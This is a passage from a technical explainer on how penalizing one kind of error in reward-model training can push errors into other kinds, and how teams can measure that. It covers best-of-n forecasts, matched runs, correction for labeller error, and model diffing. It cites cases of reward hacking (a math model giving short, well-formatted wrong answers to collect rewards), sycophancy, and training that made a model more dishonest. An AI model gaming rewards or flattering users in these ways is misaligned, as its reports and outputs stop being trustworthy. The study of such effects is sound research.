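| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Calibration turned a preference for longer responses into a preference for shorter ones in three of the five models. It probably overshot because the correlation across all prompts was about three times as large as the correlation within prompts. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, all five models ended up preferring longer solutions, and the Allen model's accuracy fell from 71.5% to 67.9%.

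Differences between prompts can mislead in this way even when the fitted curve is accurate. Suppose a hard question gets long answers with low scores and an easy one gets short answers with high scores, but within each question the longer answers score higher. Scores then fall with length across the two questions, so subtracting the overall trend strengthens the preference for length.

Removing the internal direction worked better. It weakened the correlation in all five models, and the win rate rose above 50% in four of them. Fein and colleagues say their method reduces the targeted biases without making the reward worse, but the win rate for the Allen model was 46.2%. The comparison between the two methods deserves some caution because Fein and Lamparth helped write both papers and the re-test used the calibration method with a single default setting.

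The re-test shows that a fixed set of responses can mislead even about the feature a correction targets. It does not show displacement, because Lamparth and colleagues didn't measure any other feature of the chosen responses. Most of the differences in win rate are also small, and picking among 64 samples is only a rough substitute for training.

### Thirty attempts at a correction

Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 papers that correct biases in reward models or in preference training, and found that none had the evidence needed to establish that its mitigation worked.

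| Evidence about quality after the correction | Papers |
|---|---|
| Quality falls in at least one setting | 5 |
| Quality rises, but without enough data on other features | 12 |
| The correction's effect on quality is not isolated or not measured | 13 |

For two of the five papers in the first row, the evidence of harm comes from the re-test. A third balanced the training data so that longer responses weren't preferred more often. The resulting policy lost 45% of a judge's comparisons and won 25%, and its responses were shorter than before reinforcement learning. This could be either overcorrection or harmful substitution, because nobody measured the other features.

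A few of the papers did track length or refusals. In one, refusals of harmless requests rose by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points. None measured how confident the trained model's outputs were, which is what changed in Lamparth and colleagues' own experiment.

Twelve papers report better quality, and some of those corrections may have had no side effects. A paper can miss the standard just by reporting too few measurements, so the survey doesn't show that the corrections usually failed.

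### What the two measurements miss

ΔJ and Δ_j are averages, so they can hide changes in opposite directions. Suppose half of a model's answers are right, and training makes it 10 points more confident in its wrong answers and 10 points less confident in its right ones. Its average confidence stays the same, but its confidence becomes much less useful. Δ_j alone would not show this, so detecting it requires the separate measure of how well confidence distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

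The classification also covers only the features on the list. Lamparth and colleagues cite an independent audit that tested the reward model from their training experiment on 17 attributes of responses. Ten of these attributes raised the reward model's scores even though another AI judge rated them as undesirable, including triple spaces between words, a made-up quotation from a named official and invented supporting details. The length penalty could have made any of the ten more common, but Lamparth and colleagues didn't check whether it did.

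The experimental results come from one small language model, trained on one set of prompts with one reward model, and may not hold for others. The theorems don't depend on those choices. They show that identical test scores are compatible with different outcomes, but they don't show how often each outcome occurs in practice.

Finally, a bias is different from a factual error. A long answer can be correct and a confident one can be justified, so making answers shorter or less confident doesn't in itself improve them. Removing an invented object from a caption does make it more accurate, so a penalty on such errors does net harm only if displacement outweighs that gain. A length penalty has no such built-in gain, so Lamparth and colleagues' result is better evidence that side effects can occur than that penalties on errors do more harm than good.

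### Telling a model not to hedge

In a smaller study, *Beacon*, Pandey, Puniya and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce sycophancy with instructions. They had models choose between two responses to a user, one well reasoned and one sycophantic, and sorted the wrong choices into four types. Hedging is choosing a response that avoids disagreement by being vague. A tone error is choosing a polite response over a blunter but better one. Emotional framing is choosing a response that puts reassurance ahead of analysis, and fluency bias is favouring polished writing.

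The researchers then wrote an instruction for each model aimed at its most common errors. They report each type as a share of all errors, but the test had only 75 items, so the counts are easy to recover. These are the counts for five of the models before and after the instruction.

| Model | Main target of the instruction | Hedging | Tone | Emotional framing | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
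| Gemma 2 27B | Hedging | 3 → 8 | 1 → 15 | 1 → 6 | 5 → 29 |
| Command R+ | Hedging | 6 → 12 | 0 → 0 | 3 → 2 | 10 → 14 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Emotional framing | 0 → 0 | 3 → 5 | 5 → 11 | 9 → 16 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Hedging and tone | 2 → 4 | 2 → 2 | 1 → 0 | 5 → 6 |
| GPT-4o | Hedging and tone | 2 → 1 | 2 → 2 | 1 → 2 | 5 → 5 |

The totals for Command R+ and Llama include one error each, before the instruction, that doesn't fit these three columns.

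Telling Gemma to choose the response with the strongest conviction was supposed to prevent hedging, but it made both hedging and tone errors more common. Hedging rose from 4% to 11% of the 75 items, and tone errors rose from 1% to 20%. An enthusiastic agreement can show more conviction than a careful objection. The shares of total errors suggest only that errors moved from hedging to tone, because hedging fell from 60% of errors to 28% while tone errors rose from 20% to 52%.

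GPT-4o looks more like displacement, with one fewer hedging error and one more emotional framing error, but a change of one item is too small to prove it. The error types are also uncertain because each model labelled its own errors. Since Pandey and colleagues changed only the instructions, their results can't show how a penalty during training would affect the same errors.

They also tried changing a model's internal activity by adding a vector that represents the difference between right and wrong choices. For Qwen2.5-7B, errors fell from 15 to about 11 out of 45. Cases of emotional framing dropped from seven to two, while hedging rose from four to seven. The vector came from all kinds of wrong choices, so hedging was part of the target too. The rise of three hedging cases could easily be chance.

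## How can displacement be detected in a training run?

A team can't tell from scores on a fixed set of responses whether training removed errors or moved them into other kinds, so it has to examine what its own model writes. The procedure below has six steps. Before any training, the team plants errors and selects among samples to learn which errors to watch.

| Step | Inputs | Output | Weak point |
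|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Plant errors | Correct outputs and the reward | How often each kind of error lowers the reward | Planted errors may not resemble the model's own |
| 2. Select the best of n | The untrained model and the reward | A forecast of which error rates will rise | Training can reach outputs that sampling almost never finds |
| 3. Train matched runs | The same set-up with and without the penalty | Outputs that differ because of the penalty | Cost, and variation between runs |
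| 4. Label by category | Those outputs, a labeller and a hand-checked sample | An error rate for each category | The labeller may make different mistakes on each model |
| 5. Compute the ratio | The error rates | A displacement ratio with an interval | Unstable if target errors barely fell |
| 6. Search for unlisted categories | Outputs or internal activity of both models | New categories to label | Nobody knows what the search missed |

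### Plant errors in good outputs

The team takes outputs that people have checked, makes copies that each contain one added error of a known kind, and scores the originals and the copies. If the score drops for an invented object but not for a wrong colour, colour errors are off-target, meaning the score doesn't penalise them.

*GO FIGURE* (Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues, 2020) tested ten summary metrics this way and set five conditions for a factuality metric. Its scores should lie between those of an unrelated summary and a correct one, and should fall as errors increase. Both conditions should hold for every type of error and in every domain, and the scores should agree with human judgments.

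One test of summary metrics used 500 human-written summaries from each of three text collections. A program planted up to one, two or three errors in each summary by swapping names, changing pronouns, negating verbs or replacing adjectives with their opposites. Some summaries had nothing suitable to change. XSum summaries meant to have up to three errors contained an average of 1.61 entity errors (wrong names or pronouns) or 1.28 errors of other kinds. Dividing each metric's total change by these averages gives a rough change per planted error.

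| Metric | Correct summary | Change per entity error | Change per other error |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEQA (questions about the summary) | 27.87 | −7.5 | −1.4 |
| SummaQA (questions about the article) | 4.48 | −0.84 | −0.27 |
| BERTScore (similarity of meaning) | 83.76 | −0.34 | −0.39 |
| ROUGE-1 (shared words) | 10.61 | −0.17 | +0.24 |

If FEQA were the reward, a model would lose about five times as much reward for a wrong name as for a negated verb. ROUGE-1 scores rose slightly when a program inserted errors such as negated verbs.

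Averages don't show how many errors go unpenalized, so a team should also count how often the reward changes. In this invented example, a team edits 200 correct captions in each of five ways and scores them with a learned reward.

| Change to the caption | Reward falls | Reward rises |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless rewording | 20 (10%) | 20 (10%) |
| Invented object added | 170 (85%) | 4 (2%) |
| Colour made wrong | 60 (30%) | 14 (7%) |
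| Number made wrong | 24 (12%) | 18 (9%) |
| Correct detail deleted | 8 (4%) | 84 (42%) |

The rewording row shows how often the reward changes when the content does not. Wrong numbers lower the reward about as often as rewording does, so the model has almost no incentive to avoid them. The reward partly penalizes wrong colours. Deleting a correct detail often raises the reward, so the team should expect the model to leave out correct details.

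Planted errors can be easier to detect than real ones. FEQA did well on the planted errors in XSum, but its scores on 250 model-written summaries had a correlation of 0.04 with the level of error. A good metric would have a clearly negative correlation, and BERTScore reached only −0.17. Metrics that responded wrongly to planted errors also tended to respond wrongly to real ones, so testing with planted errors is more useful for ruling out a metric as a reward than for approving one.

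The planted errors should also cover every part of an output. *Shortcomings of Question Answering Based Factuality Frameworks for Error Localization* (Kamoi, Goyal and Durrett, 2022) examines metrics that generate questions only about names and noun phrases. About a quarter of the wrong words in model-written summaries were outside those phrases. A test that planted only wrong names would not show that such metrics can miss these other errors.

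### Select the best of n samples

Next, the team samples n outputs per prompt from the untrained model, keeps the one with the highest reward and labels its errors. It repeats this with larger n to see which error rates rise. Shapira and colleagues used the same kind of selection to test their predictions about sycophancy.

The earlier four-caption example shows why this can forecast training. The model invents an object with probability 0.3 and gets an attribute wrong with probability 0.2. Selection returns an invented object only if all n samples contain one, which has probability 0.3ⁿ. Captions without an invented object tie for the highest reward, so they share the remaining probability in their original proportions.

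| | Invented object | Wrong attribute | Any error |
|---|---|---|---|
| n = 1 (untrained) | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.500 |
| n = 2 | 0.090 | 0.260 | 0.350 |
| n = 3 | 0.027 | 0.278 | 0.305 |
| n = 8 | 0.000 | 0.286 | 0.286 |
| Optimal training, β = 0.5 | 0.055 | 0.270 | 0.325 |

The trained policy falls between n = 2 and n = 3. The match is exact here because the reward has only two values. For rewards in general, *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier proofs that best-of-n selection and training with a KL constraint become equivalent in the limit.

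The method takes little work because the same samples can be used for many values of n. With 64 scored samples per prompt, a program can average over every possible subset of 2, 4 or 16. Most of that work is labelling the samples that selection might pick.

Choosing the largest n is harder. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the KL divergence between selected and ordinary outputs as

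KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n,

which is 0.6 for n = 4, 1.8 for n = 16 and 3.2 for n = 64. A team might try to choose the n whose divergence matches that of the planned training run. But Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moved a model much further from its starting point for the same improvement. The two methods looked more alike when compared at the same proxy reward, so that is the better way to match them.

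Their experiment used a large reward model in place of human judgment, and smaller reward models trained on its verdicts as proxies. As selection or training raised the proxy score, the large model's score first rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the large model's score followed

d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and d(α − β ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. The best-of-n score therefore peaks at d = α/(2β). Results for small n can look good even if stronger optimization would do harm. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) gives the usual explanation, which is that a large n turns up atypical responses that the reward model scores wrongly.

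The forecast can also miss changes that training would cause. *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) compared Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, an image generator, with a version trained on a reward for drawing the requested objects, numbers, colours and positions. On prompts whose objects the reward could recognize, the untrained model's images were correct 27.2% of the time. Choosing the best of 16 images from that model by the training reward raised this to 43.2%, but a single image from the trained model was correct 54.6% of the time. Selection therefore achieved only about 58% of the gain from training.

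Object positions caused most of the difficulty. In a separate test, a person looked through up to eight images from the untrained model for a correct one. On prompts that specified a position, such as one object to the left of another, the person found a correct image for 52% of prompts, while a single image from the trained model was correct for 92%. On the other prompts, looking through about three of the untrained model's images was enough to match the trained model.

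Bhatnagar also checked whether training had simply raised the odds of a correct image by a similar factor for every prompt. The odds rose about sixfold on average, but sampling noise couldn't explain 69% of the variation between prompts. For a model that writes programs to draw pictures, *Symbolic Graphics Programming with Large Language Models* (2025) estimates by extrapolation that matching the trained model would take at least a million samples per task.

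A rise in colour errors with n is therefore a good reason to measure colours closely during training. A constant error rate is weaker evidence that training won't increase colour errors, especially if the untrained model rarely produces the outputs that training will favour.

### Train with and without the penalty

To measure the penalty's effect, the team trains the same model with and without it, using the same prompts and the same number of steps. It repeats both runs with several random seeds, which change the order of the prompts and the outputs the model samples.

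If the reward penalizes several categories, the team can also remove one penalty at a time, as Kim and colleagues did for captions. With three categories and four seeds, this takes 20 runs: four with all the penalties, four with none, and four for each penalty removed on its own.

Suppose that 15%, 17%, 14% and 18% of attribute statements are false in four runs with an object penalty, and 10%, 11%, 9% and 10% in four runs without it. The averages are 16% and 10%. A standard t-test based on the variation between runs gives a 95% confidence interval of 3.6 to 8.4 percentage points for the difference.

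If each run produced 2,000 attribute statements, pooling the 8,000 statements from each group and treating them as independent would give an interval of 5.0 to 7.0 points. That is too narrow because it ignores differences between runs. With only two runs per group and the same spread between runs, the interval would be about 0 to 12 points, and the team couldn't rule out chance.

All the runs should stop at a step chosen in advance. Picking the best-scoring version instead, as Banerjee and colleagues did with their X-ray model, could hide side effects. The team should also report how far each run moved from the reference policy, in case one group of runs was trained harder than the other.

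A team that can't afford many full-size runs could use a smaller model, but side effects can depend on the model's size, as they did when Yao and colleagues rewarded only an analyzer's verdict.

### Label the outputs by category

People or a separate AI model should then label the errors in individual statements, not whole outputs, without knowing which run produced each output. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, found that scoring whole responses penalized Gemini models for long answers. When claims were scored separately, Gemini models were not much more prone to invention than GPT models.

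The categories also need to be narrow. Zhou and colleagues tested two models on questions that require outside knowledge. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B had almost the same average error rate, 27.2% and 27.3%. But the newer model had a higher error rate for details (44% vs. 26%) and a lower one for references (19.5% vs. 38.5%). A single knowledge category would have hidden both differences, though they aren't evidence of displacement, because the models differ in many ways.

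The labeller shouldn't resemble the training reward. Bhatnagar had people and two automatic judges compare the trained model's images with images that a vision-language model had picked from 16 samples by the untrained model. People judged the trained model better by 5.5 points. With a judge built around an object detector, as the training reward was, the gap was 10.8 points. That judge accepted 90% of the trained model's correct images but only 79% of the correct images picked from the untrained model's samples.

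The other judge, a vision-language model like the picker, put the trained model half a point behind. It accepted 35% of the wrong images that the picker had chosen, compared with 19% of the trained model's wrong images. The two judges therefore gave opposite results on the same images.

If the team knows how often the labeller makes mistakes, it can correct for them. Let e be the true error rate, s the share of real errors that the labeller flags, and f the share of correct statements that it wrongly flags. Then

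observed rate = e·s + (1 − e)·f,

so

e = (observed rate − f) / (s − f).

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which dates from 1978. The team estimates s and f by having people check a sample of the labelled statements.

A biased labeller could make displacement appear where there is none. Suppose 10% of attribute statements are false both with and without the object penalty, but the penalized model uses less common colour words, such as "teal" for "blue", and the labeller often marks them as wrong.

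| | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| True error rate | 10% | 10% |
| Real errors flagged (s) | 80% | 90% |
| Correct statements flagged (f) | 2% | 8% |
| Observed error rate | 9.8% | 16.2% |
| Corrected with each model's own s and f | 10% | 10% |
| Corrected with s and f from the unpenalized model | 10% | 18.2% |

In the raw labels, attribute errors appear to rise by more than six points, even though the true rate did not change. Checking the labeller on only one of the models makes this false rise larger, so the team has to hand-check statements from both.

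*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case of this problem. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the AI judge, Mistral Large, scored Gemma 12.7 points below Qwen. Correcting both models' scores with the same estimates of the judge's errors widened that gap to 33 points, with a 95% interval that excluded zero.

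Fiedler recommends reporting s − f for each model and the difference between the two values. The quantity s − f is 1 for a perfect labeller and 0 for one whose labels carry no information. For the biology questions, it was 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, a clear sign that the comparison was unreliable.

Another method, PPI++, did better. It starts from the error rate in the hand-checked sample, then adjusts it according to whether the labeller flags a larger or smaller share of statements in the full set than in that sample. It correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points instead of 4.8, so the correction didn't fully make up for a poor labeller.

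Hand-checking takes many labels. In one example from Lee and colleagues, an interval 10 points wide required about 200 hand labels, even with unlimited automatic labels. That interval is too wide to detect a six-point rise.

The correction can be less precise than the hand labels alone. Suppose the team checks 500 random statements from the penalized model in the table by hand. The standard error is about 1.5 points with the formula above, 1.3 if the team ignores the automatic labeller and counts the errors in those 500, and 1.0 with PPI++.

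A labeller can also detect that a summary contains an error but flag the wrong phrase. Kamoi and colleagues give the example of a summary that correctly says a person collects matchbox labels but invents the detail that they have done so for 15 years. A question-based metric generates the question "What has the person collected for 15 years?", finds no answer in the article, and flags "matchbox labels". Metrics that were good at identifying faulty summaries were often bad at locating the faulty phrase, and checking whether each word appeared in the article located it better. If errors are counted by category, the hand-checked sample should therefore record how often the labeller assigns each label to each kind of error.

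### Compute the displacement ratio

The displacement ratio is

D = (rise in off-target errors) / (fall in target errors).

In the caption example, object errors fall from 400 to 100. If attribute errors rise from 200 to 320, D is 120/300 = 0.4, so new attribute errors cancel 40% of the improvement and the total still falls. If they rise to 560, D is 360/300 = 1.2 and the total rises. A negative D means attribute errors fell too, which indicates spillover. These calculations assume that a run without the penalty would have stayed at 400 and 200. If it would not have, that run's figures are the correct baseline.

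The ratio should use error rates, because counts also change with the number of statements. If 300 of 3,000 attributes are false, the counts give a ratio of 0.33, but applying each run's error rates to the same number of statements gives a ratio of zero. In the case with 320 attribute errors, the same adjustment changes the fall in object errors from 300 to 275, and the ratio becomes 0.44.

Criminologists use a similar measure to find out whether preventing crime in one area pushes it into another. Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention*, introduced the weighted displacement quotient, which the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* gives as

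(D_after/C_after − D_before/C_before) / (R_after/C_after − R_before/C_before).

Here R is the number of crimes in the area with the prevention scheme, D is the number in the surrounding area, and C is the number in a comparison area. If C stays the same, the quotient for the figures in the caption is −0.4. The quotient has the opposite sign to the displacement ratio, so a value below −1 means that displacement erased the benefit.

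Bowers and Johnson attribute displacement to a crime-prevention scheme only if crime fell in the target area. The same rule makes sense for training. If the penalty barely reduced object errors, it can't have turned many of them into other kinds of error, and dividing by such a small reduction gives a meaningless ratio.

The ratio needs an interval because both of its parts are uncertain. If errors are independent and fairly rare, the variance of each count is roughly the count itself. The rise of 120 then has a variance of 320 + 200 = 520, and the fall of 300 has a variance of 400 + 100 = 500. A 95% interval contains every value of D for which

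|120 − 300·D| ≤ 1.96 · √(520 + 500·D²).

This gives 0.25 to 0.57. For the case with 560 attribute errors, the same calculation gives 0.97 to 1.48, so a ratio of 1.2 doesn't quite establish that total errors rose, even with 2,000 attribute statements per model.

Real intervals are usually wider, because errors cluster within captions and training runs differ. A team can allow for both by repeatedly sampling runs at random with replacement, then sampling images within each run the same way, and recomputing the ratio each time. The middle 95% of these ratios is the interval, although it is rough with only four runs per group.

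### How many statements, and how to claim no displacement

Before labelling, the team should decide how small a rise it needs to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about

n = 7.85 · [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₂ − p₁)²

statements from each group. A rise from 10% to 16% requires about 490, but a rise from 10% to 12% requires about 3,800. If each caption has four attribute statements whose errors have a correlation of 0.2, the second figure grows by 60%, to about 6,100. Labeller errors increase it further, and more statements can't make up for too few training runs.

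One of Bhatnagar's comparisons was too small in this way. On 80 prompts, people found the selected images 1.3 points worse than the trained model's, with an interval from 8.8 points worse to 6.3 points better. On all 398 prompts, the gap was 5.5 points and the interval excluded zero. Someone who saw only the smaller test might have concluded there was no difference.

A team that finds no significant rise therefore can't yet claim that there was no displacement. Before seeing the results, it has to choose the largest rise it would accept. It then has to show that the true rise is probably smaller. Suppose it chooses two percentage points, and attribute errors go from 200 to 210 out of 2,000 statements. The rise of half a point is far from significant, but the upper limit of a one-sided 95% interval is 2.1 points, so the team can't rule out a rise of two points. With the same error rates in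 4,000 statements per group, the upper limit would be 1.6 points, and the team could rule it out.

In the caption example, a two-point rise in the error rate across 2,000 attribute statements is 40 more errors, or a displacement ratio of 0.13. If the penalty has no effect on attributes, the team needs about 2,800 statements per group for an 80% chance of showing that any rise is below two points.

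Testing many categories also raises the chance of a false positive. If a team tests ten independent categories at the 5% level and nothing has changed, it has a 40% chance of finding at least one significant difference, so it needs a stricter threshold for each. To claim that no category on its list rose by more than two points, the team has to rule out a rise that large in every one.

### Search for categories nobody listed

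None of these methods detects errors that nobody thought to label. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) reports that training Claude Opus 4.7 on a dataset about business skills unexpectedly made the model more dishonest. Such data shows no sign of being risky, and there are too many possible side effects to test for each one.

One way to look for displaced errors is to give the same prompts to models trained with and without the penalty, and have another language model describe how their responses differ.

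*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested two such methods on 1,000 real user prompts. In the first, a language model lists the differences between each pair of responses, and a program groups similar differences into general descriptions. The second uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a language model's internal representation of a text into features that people can often interpret. This method looks for features that appear more often in one model's responses than in the other's.

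They then tested each description on 500 new prompts. They measured its frequency, which is the share of prompts where it fits one response better than the other, and its accuracy, which is how often the better-fitting response comes from the predicted model.

For a model trained to give risky financial advice, both methods detected the harmful advice. One description of this advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%, about 17 of the 500 prompts. Only the language-model method detected that the average response had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68 and that the model invented more facts.

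Both methods failed on a model trained to assume that its user was female, because the assumption never appeared in its responses to these prompts. They did find unintended side effects of the training, which a team checking for displacement would be looking for. One was that the model invented more facts. The description of this side effect applied to 26.5% of prompts and had an accuracy of 72%.

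Kempf and colleagues found the autoencoder and language-model methods about equally accurate. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) had reported that autoencoders found bigger differences than language models at a lower cost, but Kempf and colleagues used an improved language-model method. The methods also differ in what they describe. When a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite used more tables, the language model described the change in terms of organized information, while the autoencoder identified the characters that draw a table.

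The differences a search finds also depend on the prompts used. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) tested a similar search on three ways of changing a model, using three sets of prompts. Training a model on another model's reasoning produced 108 confirmed differences on prompts about personality and values, 25 on questions that invite common misconceptions and 13 on sentences to complete. Editing individual facts produced 41, 37 and 13 on the same three sets. Training a model to forget certain information affected factual completions but had almost no effect on responses to the personality prompts, so a search using only those prompts would have missed the change.

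Each confirmed difference from the reasoning training separated the two models' outputs with an average score of 0.70 to 0.74, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. These differences are tendencies, so a team can't use them to classify individual responses reliably.

Comparing the models' internal features might reveal changes that rarely appear in their outputs. A crosscoder learns one set of features for both models, so a researcher can look for features that matter much more in one than in the other. Most published uses compare a model before and after further training, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) extends the method to models with different designs. Finding a feature that differs doesn't establish displacement, because the feature may not affect how often the model makes mistakes.

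Auditors' success rates on specially trained test models may not carry over to an ordinary training run. *How to train your model organism* (2026) compares two test models that each showed their planted behaviour 71% of the time, although one also repeated itself in ordinary conversation. Auditors' success at finding planted behaviours varied with how well the training had preserved a model's other abilities.

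A search through hundreds of descriptions will also turn up some differences by chance. If the search suggests that the penalized model gets more dates wrong, the team should label dates as right or wrong in new outputs from every run before counting date errors in the displacement ratio.

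## Does penalizing several kinds of error at once prevent displacement?

A team that finds more colour errors after penalizing invented objects can add a penalty for wrong colours, and sometimes that is enough. When Yao and colleagues rewarded code for security as well as for passing tests, their 7B model stopped writing the insecure database queries it had learned to write when rewarded only for passing tests. But training needs a single number for each output, so the team also has to choose how to combine the scores from its checks. With some methods, a model can offset more errors of one kind by making fewer of another.

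### Four ways to combine scores

Suppose a model writes three captions for a picture, and a checker scores each caption on objects, attributes and relations, where 1 means no errors. Before training, the model's captions average 0.7 for objects, 0.8 for attributes and 0.5 for relations. The best caption by each rule is in bold.

| Caption | Objects | Attributes | Relations | Average | Product | Worst category | Worse than before training? |
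|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.4 | **0.77** | 0.36 | 0.4 | Yes, relations |
| B | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.34 | **0.7** | Yes, attributes |
| C | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.73 | **0.38** | 0.6 | **No** |

A scores highest under a weighted sum with equal weights, because a gain of 0.1 in one category always offsets a loss of 0.1 in another. C scores highest under the product. The product also lets gains in one category offset losses in another, but the lower a score is, the larger the gain needed to offset a further drop in it, and no gain can offset a zero.

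Scoring by the worst category favours B. Gains in other categories can't offset a loss in the worst one, but they also don't raise the score. A gate gives a reward only if every check passes. If passing means at least 0.7 in each category, only B passes, and improving it further would not increase the reward. A constraint that no category may get worse leaves only C. It allows trades between categories as long as each stays at or above its starting level.

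Developers often combine these rules. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) uses a weighted sum behind a gate, so a response earns nothing if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *DPRM* (2026) uses a smoothed version of the worst-category rule for scientific design tasks and adds a multiple of the average to break ties.

A constraint normally applies to a model's average over many outputs. The standard way to enforce constraints, as *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes, is to give each constrained category an adjustable weight that rises while the model violates that category's constraint. The model is therefore still training on a weighted sum at any moment.

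### Three rewards for long answers

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, ran an early test of a weighted sum. T5-large, a small language model, answered questions from supplied passages, and people marked the errors in its answers. Wu and colleagues used these marks to train three reward models. The first detects irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent parts of sentences, the second detects sentences with facts the passages don't support, and the third scores how complete the whole answer is.

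They then trained T5 with all three rewards and with each one removed. The reward models also produced the scores in this table.

| Training | Relevant parts | Factual sentences | Completeness score | Length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 51.4% | 73.5% | 0.07 | 97 |
| All three rewards | 51.6% | 82.5% | 0.27 | 102 |
| Without relevance | 24.9% | 77.1% | 0.74 | 179 |
| Without factuality | 71.6% | 64.0% | −0.18 | 78 |
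| Without completeness | 56.5% | 79.9% | 0.12 | 94 |

Without the relevance reward, the model copied long stretches of the passages, and the relevant share of its answers halved. Without the factuality reward, it tended to answer without using the passages, and a smaller share of its sentences were factual than before training. Both declines are displacement, because the remaining rewards caused them and they are measured per statement. With all three rewards, no score fell below its starting level, although relevance barely improved.

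That balance depended on the weights. With the relevance weight at 0.3, 51.3% of the parts were relevant on a separate test set, the same as before training. Lowering the weight to 0.2 reduced this to 42.5%, even though the reward still penalized irrelevant text. Raising it to 0.4 increased relevance to 63.7% but lowered completeness below its level before training. These figures are rough because the relevance model was right only 70% of the time and the factuality model 78%.

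### Why a penalized category can still get worse

Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, apply the covariance formula to rewards with several parts. If o and a are a caption's object and attribute scores, with weights w_o and w_a, the covariance of the attribute score with the total reward is

w_o · Cov(a, o) + w_a · Var(a).

Suppose object scores have a variance of 0.09 across the model's captions for a picture, attribute scores have a variance of 0.01, and their covariance is −0.02. With both weights at 1, the result for attributes is −0.02 + 0.01 = −0.01, so attributes get worse at first despite their penalty. They improve only if their weight is more than twice the weight on objects. If their weight is more than 4.5 times the weight on objects, objects get worse instead.

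In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics with equal rewards for a right answer, the required format and a suitable length. Average accuracy on three test sets fell from 55.9% to 37.5%, while the format score rose from 25.6 to 94.4. A short, well-formatted wrong answer earned two of the three rewards, and the model soon produced mostly such answers.

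Changing the weights during training to favour whichever rewards were low, unstable or not improving raised accuracy to 60.7%, but format and length scores were only about 70. The model with fixed weights still had a higher average across the three scores, at 75 against 67. The problem also depends on the model, since fixed weights raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-Math-7B from 8.5% to 15.9%.

Changing the rule doesn't reliably solve the problem either. Lu and Jiang compared nine ways of combining rewards for accuracy, brevity and clarity, including a smoothed worst-category rule and an adjustable-weight method borrowed from constrained optimization. With Qwen2.5-1.5B, accuracy peaked and then fell under eight of them, and the model failed to learn at all under the ninth. With Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy fell this way only under the fixed weighted sum. Their analysis suggests that training can get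 stuck when a model rarely produces outputs that do well on all three rewards, because the reward then has little to reinforce.

### Normalizing each reward separately

GRPO adds a complication because it usually divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *GDPO* with two outputs and two checks worth one point each. If one output passes neither check and the other passes one, their advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. The advantages are the same if the better output passes both checks, so the model gets no extra credit for the second.

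The GDPO method normalizes each reward separately before adding them. Passing both checks then gives an advantage of 1.41. *BalCapRL* (2026), a method for training image captioners, applies the same idea and proves that ordinary GRPO can't distinguish outputs whose rewards have the same total.

However, separate normalization doesn't always reveal the tradeoff. Suppose two of three captions pass only the object check and the third passes only the attribute check. All the totals are 1, so GRPO provides no training signal. Liu and colleagues give this pattern as a case where GDPO helps, but the two normalized rewards are exact opposites, so they cancel when weighted equally.

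In practice, GDPO worked best with a gate. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-7B to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens. These are the model's results on AIME, a mathematics competition.

| Reward for staying under the limit | Method | Correct | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | – | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| For any answer | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| For any answer | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
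| Only for a correct answer | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Only for a correct answer | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

When any short answer earned the length reward, even a wrong one, accuracy fell below the untrained model's level with both methods. Reducing the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how many answers were too long, because the length reward was so easy to earn. When only correct answers could earn the length reward, a model could no longer make up for a wrong answer by keeping it short.

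Liu and colleagues also added a third reward, for code that runs without errors, to the rewards for passing tests and staying short. With GDPO, the share of programs that crashed or failed to compile on one set of contest problems fell from 13.2% to 2.5%, while the pass rate hardly changed. On another set, the pass rate fell from 48.4% to 45.1%.

### Tying security to function

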